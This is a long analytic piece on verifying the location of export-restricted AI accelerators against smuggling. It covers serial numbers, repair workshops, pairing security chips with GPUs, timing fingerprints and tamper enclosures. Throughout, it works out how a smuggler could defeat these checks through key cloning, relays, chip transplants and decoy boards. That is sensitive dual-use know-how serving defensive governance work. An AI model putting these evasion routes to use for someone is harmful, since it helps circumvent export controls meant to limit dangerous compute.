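The maker could sign the block instead. That would stop an owner from inventing a serial number, but not from copying a genuine block and its signature into another board's memory. The copy would still pass the signature check, because the signature isn't tied to the chip that stores the data.

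| What the verifier receives | Can the owner invent it? | Can the owner copy it to a decoy? |
|---|---|---|
| An unsigned serial number | Yes | Yes |
| A serial number that the maker signed once | No | Yes |
| A signed answer to the verifier's own nonce | No | Only by copying the key |

A private key in an unprotected board memory would be no safer than a serial number. The verifier would receive a valid signature, but the owner could read the key and install it anywhere.

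Serial numbers aren't secret either. Many BMCs send a 16-byte identifier to anyone who requests it, without a login. Moore shows that this identifier contains the service tag on some Dell machines and the serial number on some HPE machines. More than 33,000 devices on the public internet answered the request. He also collected serial numbers, and even factory passwords, from photographs of labels in resale listings. The memory's contents are easy to copy, and labels are just as easy to move, as the staged servers in the Super Micro case allegedly showed.

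A matching serial number is therefore weak evidence that the right hardware is present, since a careful smuggler will make sure it matches. A mismatch is more informative, though it can also come from an honest repair that nobody recorded. Inspectors can use serial numbers to find mismatches and decide which GPUs to challenge.

The numbers also link records that involve no cryptography, such as invoices, customs declarations and warranty claims. If a customer in China files a warranty claim for a GPU that the registry lists in Malaysia, the regulator has a lead that no ping would have provided. It should ask for a signed answer before accusing the owner, because anyone who has seen a photograph of the label could have entered the number on the claim.

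## Can repair workshops move the parts that matter?

Workshops in China repair hundreds of restricted Nvidia GPUs a month, and factories there use production lines to move GPUs from gaming cards onto new boards. Technicians with those skills could easily move a small security chip from one board to another. They could probably learn to move an H100 too, but its identity key would go with it. None of the reports on this trade describes anyone moving one accelerator's identity to another.

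### The Shenzhen repair trade

Nvidia can't legally repair or replace restricted products in China, so independent firms do it. A Reuters story, *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025), counts about a dozen of them. Two firms in Shenzhen told Reuters anonymously that they mainly fix H100s, but also older A100s and other chips.

One firm's owners had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before they took on AI chips in late 2024. They now handle up to 500 a month and charge 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) for each. The other firm switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them in 2025. It can repair up to 200 a month and charges about 10 per cent of the GPU's original price.

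These figures count repairs, not GPUs moved between boards. The work includes running software tests and fixing fans, circuit boards, memory faults and broken parts, and some of it is simple. 3DTested's *Troublesome 16-pin connector sidelines $30,000 H200 Hopper GPU* describes the repair of an H200, the H100's successor, that failed because someone had bent the pins in its power connector. Other detailed public accounts of repairs to H200s and Blackwell data-centre GPUs are hard to find.

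The larger Shenzhen firm has a test room for 256 servers, where it checks repairs in conditions like those in a customer's data centre. This suggests that repaired H100s can work under load, but neither firm gave a success rate. An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that using restricted products without approved support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically." But customers pay for hundreds of repairs a month, so they apparently find the chips worth using.

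Owners of smuggled GPUs have good reason to pay for repairs. Industry sources told Reuters that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, and some smuggled ones have run around the clock for years. Replacements are expensive. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports prices of up to $3.4 million per server, five to six times the US price.

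Gamers Nexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025), the written version of a documentary, describes shops that salvage chips from the dead boards of banned GPUs and build cards with more memory than Nvidia's own. A GPU's package connects to its board through a grid of tiny solder balls. To reuse the package, a repairer desolders it, cleans off the old solder and attaches new balls, a process called reballing. One repairer thought this was no big deal. The film-makers also met a buyer in the United States who stripped graphics cards and shipped only the GPUs to Chinese companies.

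### Turning gaming cards into server cards

The best-documented conversions use Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Doubling the memory lets it run larger AI models. According to Tom's Hardware's *$142 upgrade kit and spare modules*, sellers in China offer a kit with a cooler and a new board that holds memory chips on both sides. A Russian technician known as VIK-on moved the GPU and its twelve memory chips from an ordinary card to one of these boards, added twelve more chips, and installed modified firmware.

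The extra memory costs $288 if the technician has no spare chips, which brings the upgrade to $430. With the original card at its list price of $1,599, the total is $2,029, and the finished card sells for about $3,320 in China. No failure rate is available, but if every failure ruined the card and all the parts, a converter would need to succeed about 61 per cent of the time to break even, before paying for labour. A workshop that stays in business at these prices probably succeeds more often than that.

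At least some gaming GPUs don't need the board they were sold with. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's unreleased RTX 3070 Ti 16GB comes to life* describes a GPU that worked on the board of a different model. A memory upgrade can also leave the GPU on its original board, as when the repair service in Nasir (2026), *GPU repair service will upgrade the 11GB of VRAM*, doubles the memory of an older card, the RTX 2080 Ti.

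Factories have since moved on to the RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes. 3DTested's *RTX 5090s get ready to blow with AI-focused makeovers in China* describes a video by Ajian Talk, a creator on the Chinese site Bilibili, that shows a production line at CT, a Shenzhen company. Workers test new retail cards and reject faulty ones. Machines then lift off the GPU and memory chips, reball them, and solder them to narrower boards, so that eight finished cards fit in one server. Each card has to pass a 24-hour test with repeated restarts. The article doesn't give the pass rate, which would show roughly how often the conversion damages cards, since workers remove the faulty ones first.

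The scale of this work is uncertain. *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (Fox and Lion, 2026) gives an estimate of thousands of cards a day, based on leaked footage. Nguyễn (2026), in *Hàng trăm card RTX 5090 bị tháo lấy chip*, reports hundreds of cards in total, which is still well beyond hobby scale.

| Work | What moved | Reported volume | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
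| Repairs to H100s, A100s and other AI chips | Small board parts; the firms didn't say whether they also moved GPUs | Up to 700 a month at two firms | One firm has a 256-server test room |
| H200 repair | Nothing between boards; the technician fixed a power connector | One card | The repair succeeded |
| RTX 2080 Ti upgrade | Memory chips | A commercial service; no figures | No test results |
| RTX 4090 conversion | Packaged GPU and memory chips | On sale in China; no figures | A buyer ran benchmarks on one |
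| RTX 5090 conversion | Packaged GPU and memory chips | Hundreds in total, or thousands a day | 24-hour test of each card |

The benchmarks come from Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration*. TechPowerUp reported that factories stress-tested even the early RTX 4090 conversions.

Three Tom's Hardware articles describe difficult repairs by the same experienced repairer. In *Repair wizard converts an RTX 4080 into 4080 Super using BGA magic*, he moved a GPU to another board and almost failed to get it to start. In *Dead RTX 5090 with a cracked PCB gets urgent surgery*, he revived a card with a cracked board but had to replace one memory chip twice. In *Dead RTX 4090 gets cooked beyond salvation*, he couldn't save a converted 48-gigabyte RTX 4090, and he considers such cards unreliable. But a repairer mostly sees the cards that break, so we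 can't tell from his experience how many keep working.

### Cards with no GPU

Each conversion leaves behind an original board with no GPU, and some of these boards are resold inside cards that look complete. Tom's Hardware's *Used RTX 4090 from eBay shows up with no GPU chip* describes a buyer whose second-hand card produced no picture. A repair shop opened it and found no GPU or memory. The repairer said he received such cards all the time.

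Cards that have been stripped of parts can be hard to spot. 3DTested's *eBay seller gets scammed as customer returns $4,000 RTX 5090* mentions an empty card whose only outward sign of tampering was a damaged screw. Another empty card arrived in packaging that looked factory-sealed.

A data-centre card with its GPU removed would make a better dummy than the replicas in the Super Micro case, because its board, cooler and label would be genuine. It would still fail a challenge to the GPU's key. But if the board had an external root of trust (eRoT), a workshop could remove the GPU and leave that chip in place, next to the flash memory it attests. If the eRoT could run without the GPU and a location scheme accepted its signature, the empty card could pass.

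The smuggler would then need another board for the GPU. None of these reports mentions a conversion kit for the H100, whose board is more specialised than a gaming card's. He could use a board from an H100 whose GPU has failed, and a firm that repairs hundreds of H100s a month probably has some of these boards. It isn't publicly known whether an H100 would start with a different eRoT.

### Why an H100 is harder to move

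A gaming card's memory chips sit on the board around the GPU, whereas an H100's memory stacks are inside the package with the compute die. Adding memory to an RTX 4090 is therefore almost no evidence that a workshop could replace an H100's memory. The Shenzhen firms do offer to repair memory faults, but Reuters doesn't explain how. They may replace the whole package, or set the GPU to avoid the faulty memory. Technicians already set gaming cards to avoid faulty memory, which is why some 24-gigabyte RTX 3090s now have only 20 gigabytes.

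Moving a complete H100 package is a closer match to what the conversion factories do, and in one respect it is simpler, because there are no separate memory chips to move. But the package is large, and large packages warp. Solder on modern boards melts at about 220 °C. For each degree of heating, silicon expands by about 3 parts in a million and the package's base by about 15. Over 40 millimetres and 200 degrees, the difference is

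(15 − 3) × 10⁻⁶ × 200 × 40 mm ≈ 0.1 mm.

The layers can't slide past one another, so the package bends. Its corners may lift away from the board while the solder balls in the middle flatten and merge. Manufacturers face the same problem, but they have the package's specifications and can tune their ovens over thousands of units.

Heat is difficult to control as well. A server board contains a lot of copper, which draws heat away from the solder, so the technician has to warm the whole board before the joints will melt. If some joints are still solid when the technician lifts the package, they can tear the contacts from the board. Too much heat can damage the memory stacks. The package also has to survive being heated once to remove it, again to attach new solder balls, and a third time to mount it.

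The number of joints makes small error rates matter. If each joint fails with probability f, independently of the others, the chance that all n joints work is

(1 − f)ⁿ.

A package 55 millimetres square, with balls one millimetre apart, has room for about 3,000. A TPM might have 32 contacts.

| Failures per joint | TPM, 32 joints | Large package, 3,000 joints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 97% | 5% |
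| 1 in 10,000 | 99.7% | 74% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.97% | 97% |

In a real package, many balls supply power, and the GPU can work without a few of them. This makes a move more likely to succeed, but warping makes it less likely because it tends to damage many joints at once. A technician careful enough to move a TPM almost every time could still fail almost every time with an H100.

The gaming factories' GPUs also have many solder balls, so their work shows that good equipment can lower the error rate. But a mistake with an H100 costs far more. Each GPU costs $30,000, so a workshop that ruined one in ten would lose an average of $3,000 per attempt, more than the larger Shenzhen firm charges for its most expensive repairs.

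### What a transplant service would cost

A smuggler gains nothing from this difficult work if the verifier challenges the GPU's own key, because the key moves with the GPU. Moving a whole H100 module is far easier because the module plugs in, but the key still moves with the GPU.

If the verifier accepts a separate security chip's signature instead, moving that chip is cheap. Replacing a small chip is ordinary board repair, and a plug-in TPM needs no soldering. If a transplant cost as much as the larger firm's repairs, moving one TPM from an eight-GPU server would add less than 1 per cent to the cost of a $300,000 machine.

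The two Shenzhen firms could together do 700 such jobs a month if each took as long as their usual repairs. At that rate, they would need about ten weeks for the estimated 1,700 servers in the Super Micro case. Moving a separate eRoT for each of the 13,600 GPUs would take about 19 months, though a planned replacement should be quicker than a repair that starts with finding the fault. The smuggler wouldn't have to send the decoy's parts through Shenzhen, because a workshop in Malaysia could remove the chips before the servers left.

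No identity transplant has been reported, but that is only weak evidence that workshops can't do one. Workshops' customers want a working GPU, and most have had no reason to care where its identity appears to be. Some would start to care if exporters had to pass regular location checks. Investigators could watch second-hand markets for empty H100 boards and loose eRoTs, much as empty RTX 4090s pointed to the conversion trade. But smugglers who needed those parts for decoys wouldn't sell them, so investigators might find only the parts smugglers didn't need.

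## Can a separate key holder be tied to one compute die?

A technician can easily move a security chip, so a regulator who accepts its signature needs to know that the accelerator is still beside it. The maker could program the chip to sign only after detecting a particular GPU on the same board. But the chip can identify that GPU only by a secret inside the GPU or a physical trait unique to it, and a smuggler can attack either one instead. Tying the chip to the GPU therefore still depends on something in the compute die that nobody can copy.

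There are four main ways to bind them:

| Binding | Transplant of the security chip | Clone | Relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic pairing: the two chips authenticate each other | Fails, because the chip won't sign without its GPU | Works if the smuggler copies the right key from either chip | Works unless the security chip times the GPU's answer |
| Functional dependence: the GPU won't run without the security chip | Leaves the smuggler with a useless GPU | Works, because the original chip can travel with the GPU | Works if the GPU needs only occasional messages |
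| Physical fingerprint of the GPU | Fails | Needs a fast, accurate simulation instead of a key | Works if the smuggler can speed up the test slightly |
| Tamper-responding enclosure around both chips | Fails if opening the enclosure erases the key | Much harder, unless a flaw leaks the key without a breach | Unaffected |

### Pairing the chips with keys

In the simplest arrangement, the maker stores the same secret key, P, in both chips at the factory. Before answering a landmark, they run this exchange:

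1. The security chip sends the GPU a nonce, N₁, and starts a clock.
2. The GPU picks its own nonce, N₂, and returns it with the code M(P, "GPU", N₁, N₂). Computing M requires P.
3. The security chip stops the clock, computes the same code and compares the two.
4. The security chip sends back M(P, "chip", N₁, N₂), which shows the GPU that its partner is present.
5. The security chip signs the landmark's nonce.

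The labels "GPU" and "chip" stop an impostor from passing the check by sending the security chip's own codes back to it. The weakness is that both chips hold P, so a smuggler who extracts it from either one can put it in a decoy next to the transplanted security chip.

Separate key pairs avoid this weakness. SPDM, the protocol that server components already use to authenticate themselves, supports mutual authentication:

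1. The two chips agree on a protocol version and a set of algorithms.
2. The security chip fetches the GPU's certificate.
3. The security chip sends a random number and a temporary public key.
4. The GPU replies with its own random number and temporary public key, signs a record of the exchange so far, and requests that the security chip authenticate itself too.
5. The GPU fetches the security chip's certificate.
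6. The security chip signs the record, and the GPU checks the signature.
7. Each chip combines its temporary private key with the other's temporary public key. Both get the same secret, from which they derive keys to protect later messages.

As with dies in one package, certificates alone don't show that the GPU and the security chip belong together, so the maker must also record the GPU's public key in the security chip.

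Nvidia's GPUs aren't paired even with their host CPU. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* points out that a GPU's attestation report isn't bound to a particular protected virtual machine, which made Chuang and colleagues' cuckoo attack possible.

A check at startup isn't enough, because the smuggler could start both chips together and then remove the GPU while keeping the security chip powered. SPDM can end a session when regular "heartbeat" messages stop, but it's better for the security chip to require a new answer from the GPU before every signature.

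Even then, the decoy could forward the security chip's messages to the GPU in Shenzhen. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the decoy doesn't need to read or change the messages. To detect this, the security chip has to time the GPU's answer, which is much easier than timing an answer over the internet. Suppose the exchange normally takes 0.1 milliseconds and the chip allows 1 millisecond. A relay to Shenzhen would increase that to about 26 milliseconds, so the smuggler would have to slow the chip's clock to about a twenty-sixth of its normal speed to stay within the limit.

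To be that fast, the timed step should use a code computed with the session key, since a full signature takes longer and its timing varies more. The session key then needs as much protection as the identity key, because a decoy with a copy of it could answer immediately.

Pairing also creates a choice for the smuggler. Let a be the cost of copying the security chip's identity key, b the cost of copying the GPU's key, and t the cost of moving the security chip. He can copy the identity key, after which nothing checks for the GPU, or he can move the chip and give the decoy a copy of the GPU's key. Each decoy therefore costs him

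min(a, t + b).

If the landmark instead challenges both chips itself, he has to defeat both, which costs

min(a, t) + b.

A decoy costs an attacker at least as much under two direct challenges as under pairing. With invented costs of $100 for a, $2,000 for b and $20 for t, it costs $2,020 under two direct challenges and $100 under pairing. A regulator should therefore challenge the GPU's own key wherever it can verify one. Pairing makes more sense for an accelerator that holds a secret but has no certified key, or that can't answer a landmark quickly and consistently.

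### Making the GPU depend on its partner

A maker could also design the GPU so that it won't run without its security chip. If the smuggler left the chip in Malaysia, the GPU wouldn't run in Shenzhen. O'Gara and colleagues call one version of this component pairing, in which parts compare identifiers and won't work in new combinations. They suggest it as a defence against factories that rebuild gaming cards for data centres. The identifiers would need cryptographic protection, because a smuggler can copy a plain serial number.

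People have got around such measures on phones and games consoles. On the iPhone 13, a small chip tied the screen to the phone, and Face ID stopped working if a repairer fitted another screen. Skilled repairers transplanted the chip from the old screen to the new one, until Apple removed the restriction in a software update. Microsoft gave each Xbox 360 a key that matched one in its disc drive. Hobbyists cloned the drive's key by reading it from the original drive and writing it to a replacement.

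An accelerator could depend on its partner in several ways. The weakest is a check at startup. A smuggler could relay this check, because a 26-millisecond delay hardly matters when a server takes minutes to start. If firmware performs the check, the smuggler might also use a voltage fault to skip it.

A manufacturer could instead encrypt something the GPU needs. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider encrypting the firmware, but warn that a sophisticated attacker would need to obtain the unencrypted version only once to unlock all their devices. One dishonest employee of the manufacturer could leak it. Encrypting calibration settings specific to one die would be better, although someone who knew the tuning procedure could work them out again.

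In Petrie and Aarne's strongest version, which they call an interlock, the partner sits on the accelerator's main data path and is the only way in for data and instructions. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with other GPUs. If the interlock were on that link and the smuggler left it in Malaysia, he would have to send up to 7.2 terabits a second between there and Shenzhen for every GPU. The GPU would also have to reject traffic that bypassed the interlock, because otherwise he could connect the GPU directly. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the link would take the equivalent of about 3 per cent of an H100's computing power, and encrypting all its memory traffic about 11 per cent.

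None of these designs protects against a cloned key. If a smuggler copies the security chip's identity key into a decoy, he can ship the original chip with the GPU, and the GPU will still detect the chip it is paired with.

The same problem affects licensing, where the GPU depends on a remote authority instead of a nearby chip. O'Gara and colleagues describe a scheme in which a signed licence names one device and allows it a set amount of computation. The chip checks the signature, counts its work, and slows down or stops when the allowance runs out. Intel already sells licences that unlock features on some of its processors. A regulator could renew a GPU's licence only after a successful ping, so that a missing GPU would eventually stop working. But a decoy with a copy of the GPU's key could pass the ping and collect the licence, which the smuggler could send to Shenzhen.

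Functional dependence also makes repairs more expensive, because a $30,000 GPU stops working when a security chip worth a few dollars fails. If one security chip in 1,000 failed each year, about 14 of the estimated 13,600 GPUs in the Super Micro case would stop working annually. This would cost $408,000 a year if nobody could pair those GPUs with new security chips.

The maker could let authorised workshops pair replacements, but a smuggler who obtained their tools could use them too. Requiring the maker's online approval for each pairing would be safer. The maker could then refuse until it had the old chip back, or at least tell the regulator to stop accepting the old chip's key.

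Software can also cause failures. In 2016, an update disabled iPhones with replacement home buttons fitted by unauthorised repairers, and Apple had to issue another update to restore them. A similar mistake in a data centre could stop thousands of accelerators at once.

### Identifying a GPU by its physical traits

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying a GPU without a key. Small manufacturing differences affect how quickly parts of a GPU reach shared memory, and ordinary software can measure these timing differences. The program runs on all the GPU's streaming multiprocessors, the groups of circuits that work in parallel. In each round, one thread (a single sequence of instructions) per multiprocessor waits for a chosen delay, then reads a shared counter and adds one to it as quickly as it can. The number it reads shows the order in which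 it reached the counter. The complete list of these numbers is the fingerprint.

A single fixed fingerprint would be useless, because the owner could record and replay it. The landmark therefore sends a seed, a number that determines which threads take part and how long each waits. A new seed gives a new fingerprint, so the seed works like a nonce.

To compare two fingerprints, a and b, Tee and Happel add up the differences between their entries:

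D = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|.

The experiment used 24 H200s rented through a cloud service. The program ran ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. For each GPU and seed, eight runs served as references and two as tests. A test counted as correct if the closest reference came from the same GPU.

| Method | Correct identifications | 95% confidence interval |
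|---|---|---|
| One test run | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
| Better match of two test runs | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

These are good results for a method that needs no new hardware, but each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which is a serious problem for a ping. If the owner makes the program 1 per cent faster, he gains 29 milliseconds, enough for the GPU to be 2,900 km further away by fibre. The relay from Singapore to Shenzhen takes 26 milliseconds, which a speed-up of 0.9 per cent would offset. Tee and Happel warn that an owner might achieve this by optimising the program or overclocking the GPU. Normal variation in the running time would also help him, since the landmark has to allow for it.

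Splitting the test into many shorter ones might solve this. The landmark could send 1,000 small seeds one after another, each taking the GPU 2.9 milliseconds to answer. A relay would add 26 milliseconds to every answer, far more than the owner could save by running the program faster. Nobody appears to have tried this. Tee and Happel's program warms up the GPU before it starts measuring, and shorter tests might not give equally clear fingerprints.

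It is also uncertain how well the method would work at scale. If 1.2 per cent of single runs failed among 13,600 GPUs, each round of checks would produce about 163 errors. The paired runs produced no errors, but their confidence interval allows for a failure rate as high as 1.5 per cent, or 204 GPUs. These figures are only a rough guide, because Tee and Happel searched for the closest match among 24 GPUs, whereas a landmark would compare each response with one expected GPU. The landmark would need a cut-off loose enough to accept honest GPUs despite the noise, but strict enough to reject other H200s. If the cut-off were too loose, a smuggler could leave one H200 in Malaysia to respond on behalf of several.

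Registering one GPU would also take almost 12 hours, because using a new seed each day for five years requires 1,825 seeds, and each seed needs eight reference runs. The regulator would have to keep the results secret, because a decoy with a stolen copy could look up the right answer. A registry of public keys wouldn't need to be secret.

Tee and Happel haven't established whether the fingerprints survive transport, restarts, temperature changes or years of use. To correct for ageing, a landmark would need a model of how the GPU changes, or enough tolerance to cover the changes. Saving the latest fingerprint wouldn't be enough, because the next check would use a different seed.

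A smuggler might build a model too. Physically unclonable functions (PUFs), circuits whose output depends on manufacturing differences, have often turned out to be predictable. In one well-known type, the arbiter PUF, a signal races along two paths, and the challenge sets the switches on the way. The time difference is approximately

Δ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where the x values come from the challenge and the w values from the chip's delays. The answer is 1 or 0 depending on which path wins. An attacker who collects enough answers can estimate the w values and predict the rest. In 2010, Ulrich Rührmair and colleagues did this for a simple 64-stage design with about 99 per cent accuracy, using only a few thousand answers.

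The race inside an H200 is more complicated, but the owner can collect nearly 30,000 complete fingerprints a day from each GPU. To fool a landmark, the owner's simulation would also have to finish as quickly as the real GPU. Tee and Happel leave this question open and call for repeated attempts to break the method. They also suggest developing several fingerprinting programs and keeping some in reserve.

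Fingerprinting could be useful sooner to an inspector on site, because they don't need to infer distance from the running time. A decoy with a copied key would sign the inspector's nonce correctly but fail the fingerprint test.

### Sealing both chips in an enclosure

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) are a proposed way for AI developers to prove how they use their chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that contains the AI chip, its memory and a "guarantee processor", which monitors the chip and signs statements about it. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secrets inside, including the signing key, and could also permanently disable the AI chip.

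Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to detect a breach. A fine conductor can run back and forth through the walls, so that a hole changes its resistance or capacitance. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, voltage faults and sudden temperature changes. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes a system that sends radio waves through the inside of a computer's case and detects changes in how they travel. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) reports that this approach works in a running server, but Petrie and Aarne note that the original tests used only metal probes.

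For location checks, it is usually enough to erase the key when someone opens the enclosure. If a smuggler opened it to leave the key holder behind as a decoy, the decoy couldn't sign. Destroying the AI chip would be a further deterrent, because it would also prevent him from running the GPU without an identity after opening the enclosure in Shenzhen. The enclosure could destroy the chip by discharging capacitors into it, setting antifuses that stop it from working, or igniting a thin layer of reactive material on its surface.

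The enclosure also blocks most ways of copying the key, since an attacker has to reach the chip to disturb its voltage or read its fuses. It doesn't block attacks that exploit a software flaw, and the chip's power use or radio emissions could still leak information through the walls. It also doesn't react if someone moves the whole sealed unit to Shenzhen and relays its answers, so landmarks would still need to time the replies.

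#### Batteries, heat and false alarms

Active sensors need power even when the server is off, so older enclosures contain batteries. Obermaier and Immler (2018) argue in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* that batteries make devices harder to ship and store, and provide too little power for sensitive measurements. They prefer enclosures that act as PUFs. When the device starts, it measures the enclosure's electrical properties and derives a key from them. A hole changes the measurements, so the device can no longer derive the key or decrypt its secrets, even if the attacker made the hole while the power was off.

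These enclosures have to tolerate harmless changes but still detect small holes, which *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) calls a "dilemma". This problem could be worse around an AI accelerator, because its temperature changes with its workload. Petrie and Aarne add that deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to catch an attack on a running device. O'Gara and colleagues suggest switching to continuous monitoring once the device has its key.

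Cooling is also difficult. One Nvidia B200 can use up to 1,200 watts, according to Petrie and Aarne. Air cooling needs openings in the enclosure, though metal foam could block a straight path for tools. Liquid cooling could use a closed loop inside the enclosure that passes heat to a second loop at the wall.

A larger enclosure is easier to design but harder to maintain. If each GPU has probability f of needing repair in a year, the chance that at least one of n will is

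1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If f were 5 per cent (an invented figure), the chance of at least one failure would be 34 per cent for an eight-GPU server and 97.5 per cent for a rack of 72. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that nobody has to open the enclosure after a few failures.

Even rare false alarms matter. One per GPU per century would mean 136 a year among 13,600 GPUs. If each one destroyed a $30,000 GPU, the annual loss would be $4.1 million. Erasing only the key would leave the GPU usable, but an inspector would have to visit before the regulator could trust a new key.

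#### How far along are they?

Enclosures have protected small cryptographic devices for decades. Petrie and Aarne count four such devices on sale, from IBM and a company called Private Machines, that have the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for this equipment. They know of no public break of those four, although someone broke an older IBM device. They think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device.

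Little has been published because manufacturers keep their designs secret. The 2025 radio study cites attacks that bypassed tamper detection in chips and others that used fine needles to get past the protection of payment terminals. The 2019 talk *Physical Unclonable Functions*, given at a Chaos Computer Club event, noted that researchers had questioned the security of commercial enclosures and that makers had discontinued some of them. Weingart, then at IBM, surveyed attacks on such devices in *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems*. Some needed little skill, while others needed trained people and considerable resources.

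Enclosures for AI accelerators are still at an early stage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists tamper-proof server enclosures among the things that someone still has to design and manufacture. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classes on-chip compute metering, including the FlexHEG version, as plausible but without a working prototype. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype, but it measures an accelerator's power use.

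TamperSec, where Happel works, is developing enclosures for AI hardware. In a hiring notice on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h writes that the product prevents changes to AI chips even at nanometre scale. The company doesn't appear to have published test results to support this. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) lists its enclosures among proposed rather than established solutions.

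A simpler enclosure might be enough if inspectors can visit. Ansari argues for hardware that reveals tampering instead of trying to make it impossible, as nuclear inspectors do with seals. If a smuggler had opened a fraction x of the enclosures at a site, an inspector who checked m at random would find at least one with probability of about

1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

If he had opened 10 per cent of them, 30 checks would expose him 96 per cent of the time. This assumes that inspectors can recognise a broken seal and that the smuggler can't replace it. Petrie and Aarne report that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but they doubt that anyone could do so unnoticed across much of a data centre.

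### What can be added to GPUs already sold?

| Measure | Possible on existing GPUs? | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| A shared pairing key | Only if the GPU has spare protected storage | The maker's help and a trusted person on site |
| SPDM pairing | Perhaps, on boards with an external root of trust (eRoT) | New firmware for both chips and a record of the GPU's public key |
| A licence check in firmware | Perhaps | Firmware signed by the maker, and a block on reinstalling older versions |
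| A dependence built into the silicon | No | A new GPU design |
| Fingerprinting | Yes | Reference runs on a GPU whose identity somebody has confirmed |
| An enclosure around a server or rack | In principle | A finished product, suitable cooling and supervised installation |

New silicon would take the longest to deploy. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding FlexHEG hardware to leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and that older accelerators would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for frontier AI. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that developers could design and test one version in under two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues see external devices as perhaps the best way to make existing hardware verifiable, but note that the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip.

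Firmware is quicker to distribute, but only the maker can sign it, and owners may refuse to install it. A smuggled GPU can keep its old firmware indefinitely. A licence check added by an update would therefore mainly affect honest owners, unless the GPU shipped with firmware that already required renewals.

Every retrofit also depends on the right GPU being in the server at installation. If the smuggler has already replaced a GPU, a technician who pairs a security chip with the replacement or seals it in an enclosure will give the wrong GPU a trusted identity. Before installation, the regulator should have an inspector challenge the GPU's own key and compare it with the maker's records. Someone could already have copied that key, so the inspector should also run a demanding computation to confirm that the hardware is a working accelerator of the right model.

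Some proposals leave the accelerators unchanged. Cankaya and colleagues would install devices on the cables between a data centre and the outside world to record digests of all traffic. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes another design that works with existing hardware and doesn't rely on PUFs, seals or signing keys as its only defence. Both are intended for checking what a known data centre computes, and both require physical security at the site. The guards and inspectors already there can also make sure that nobody removes the accelerators. An exporter with customers in many countries is unlikely to have that kind of access.
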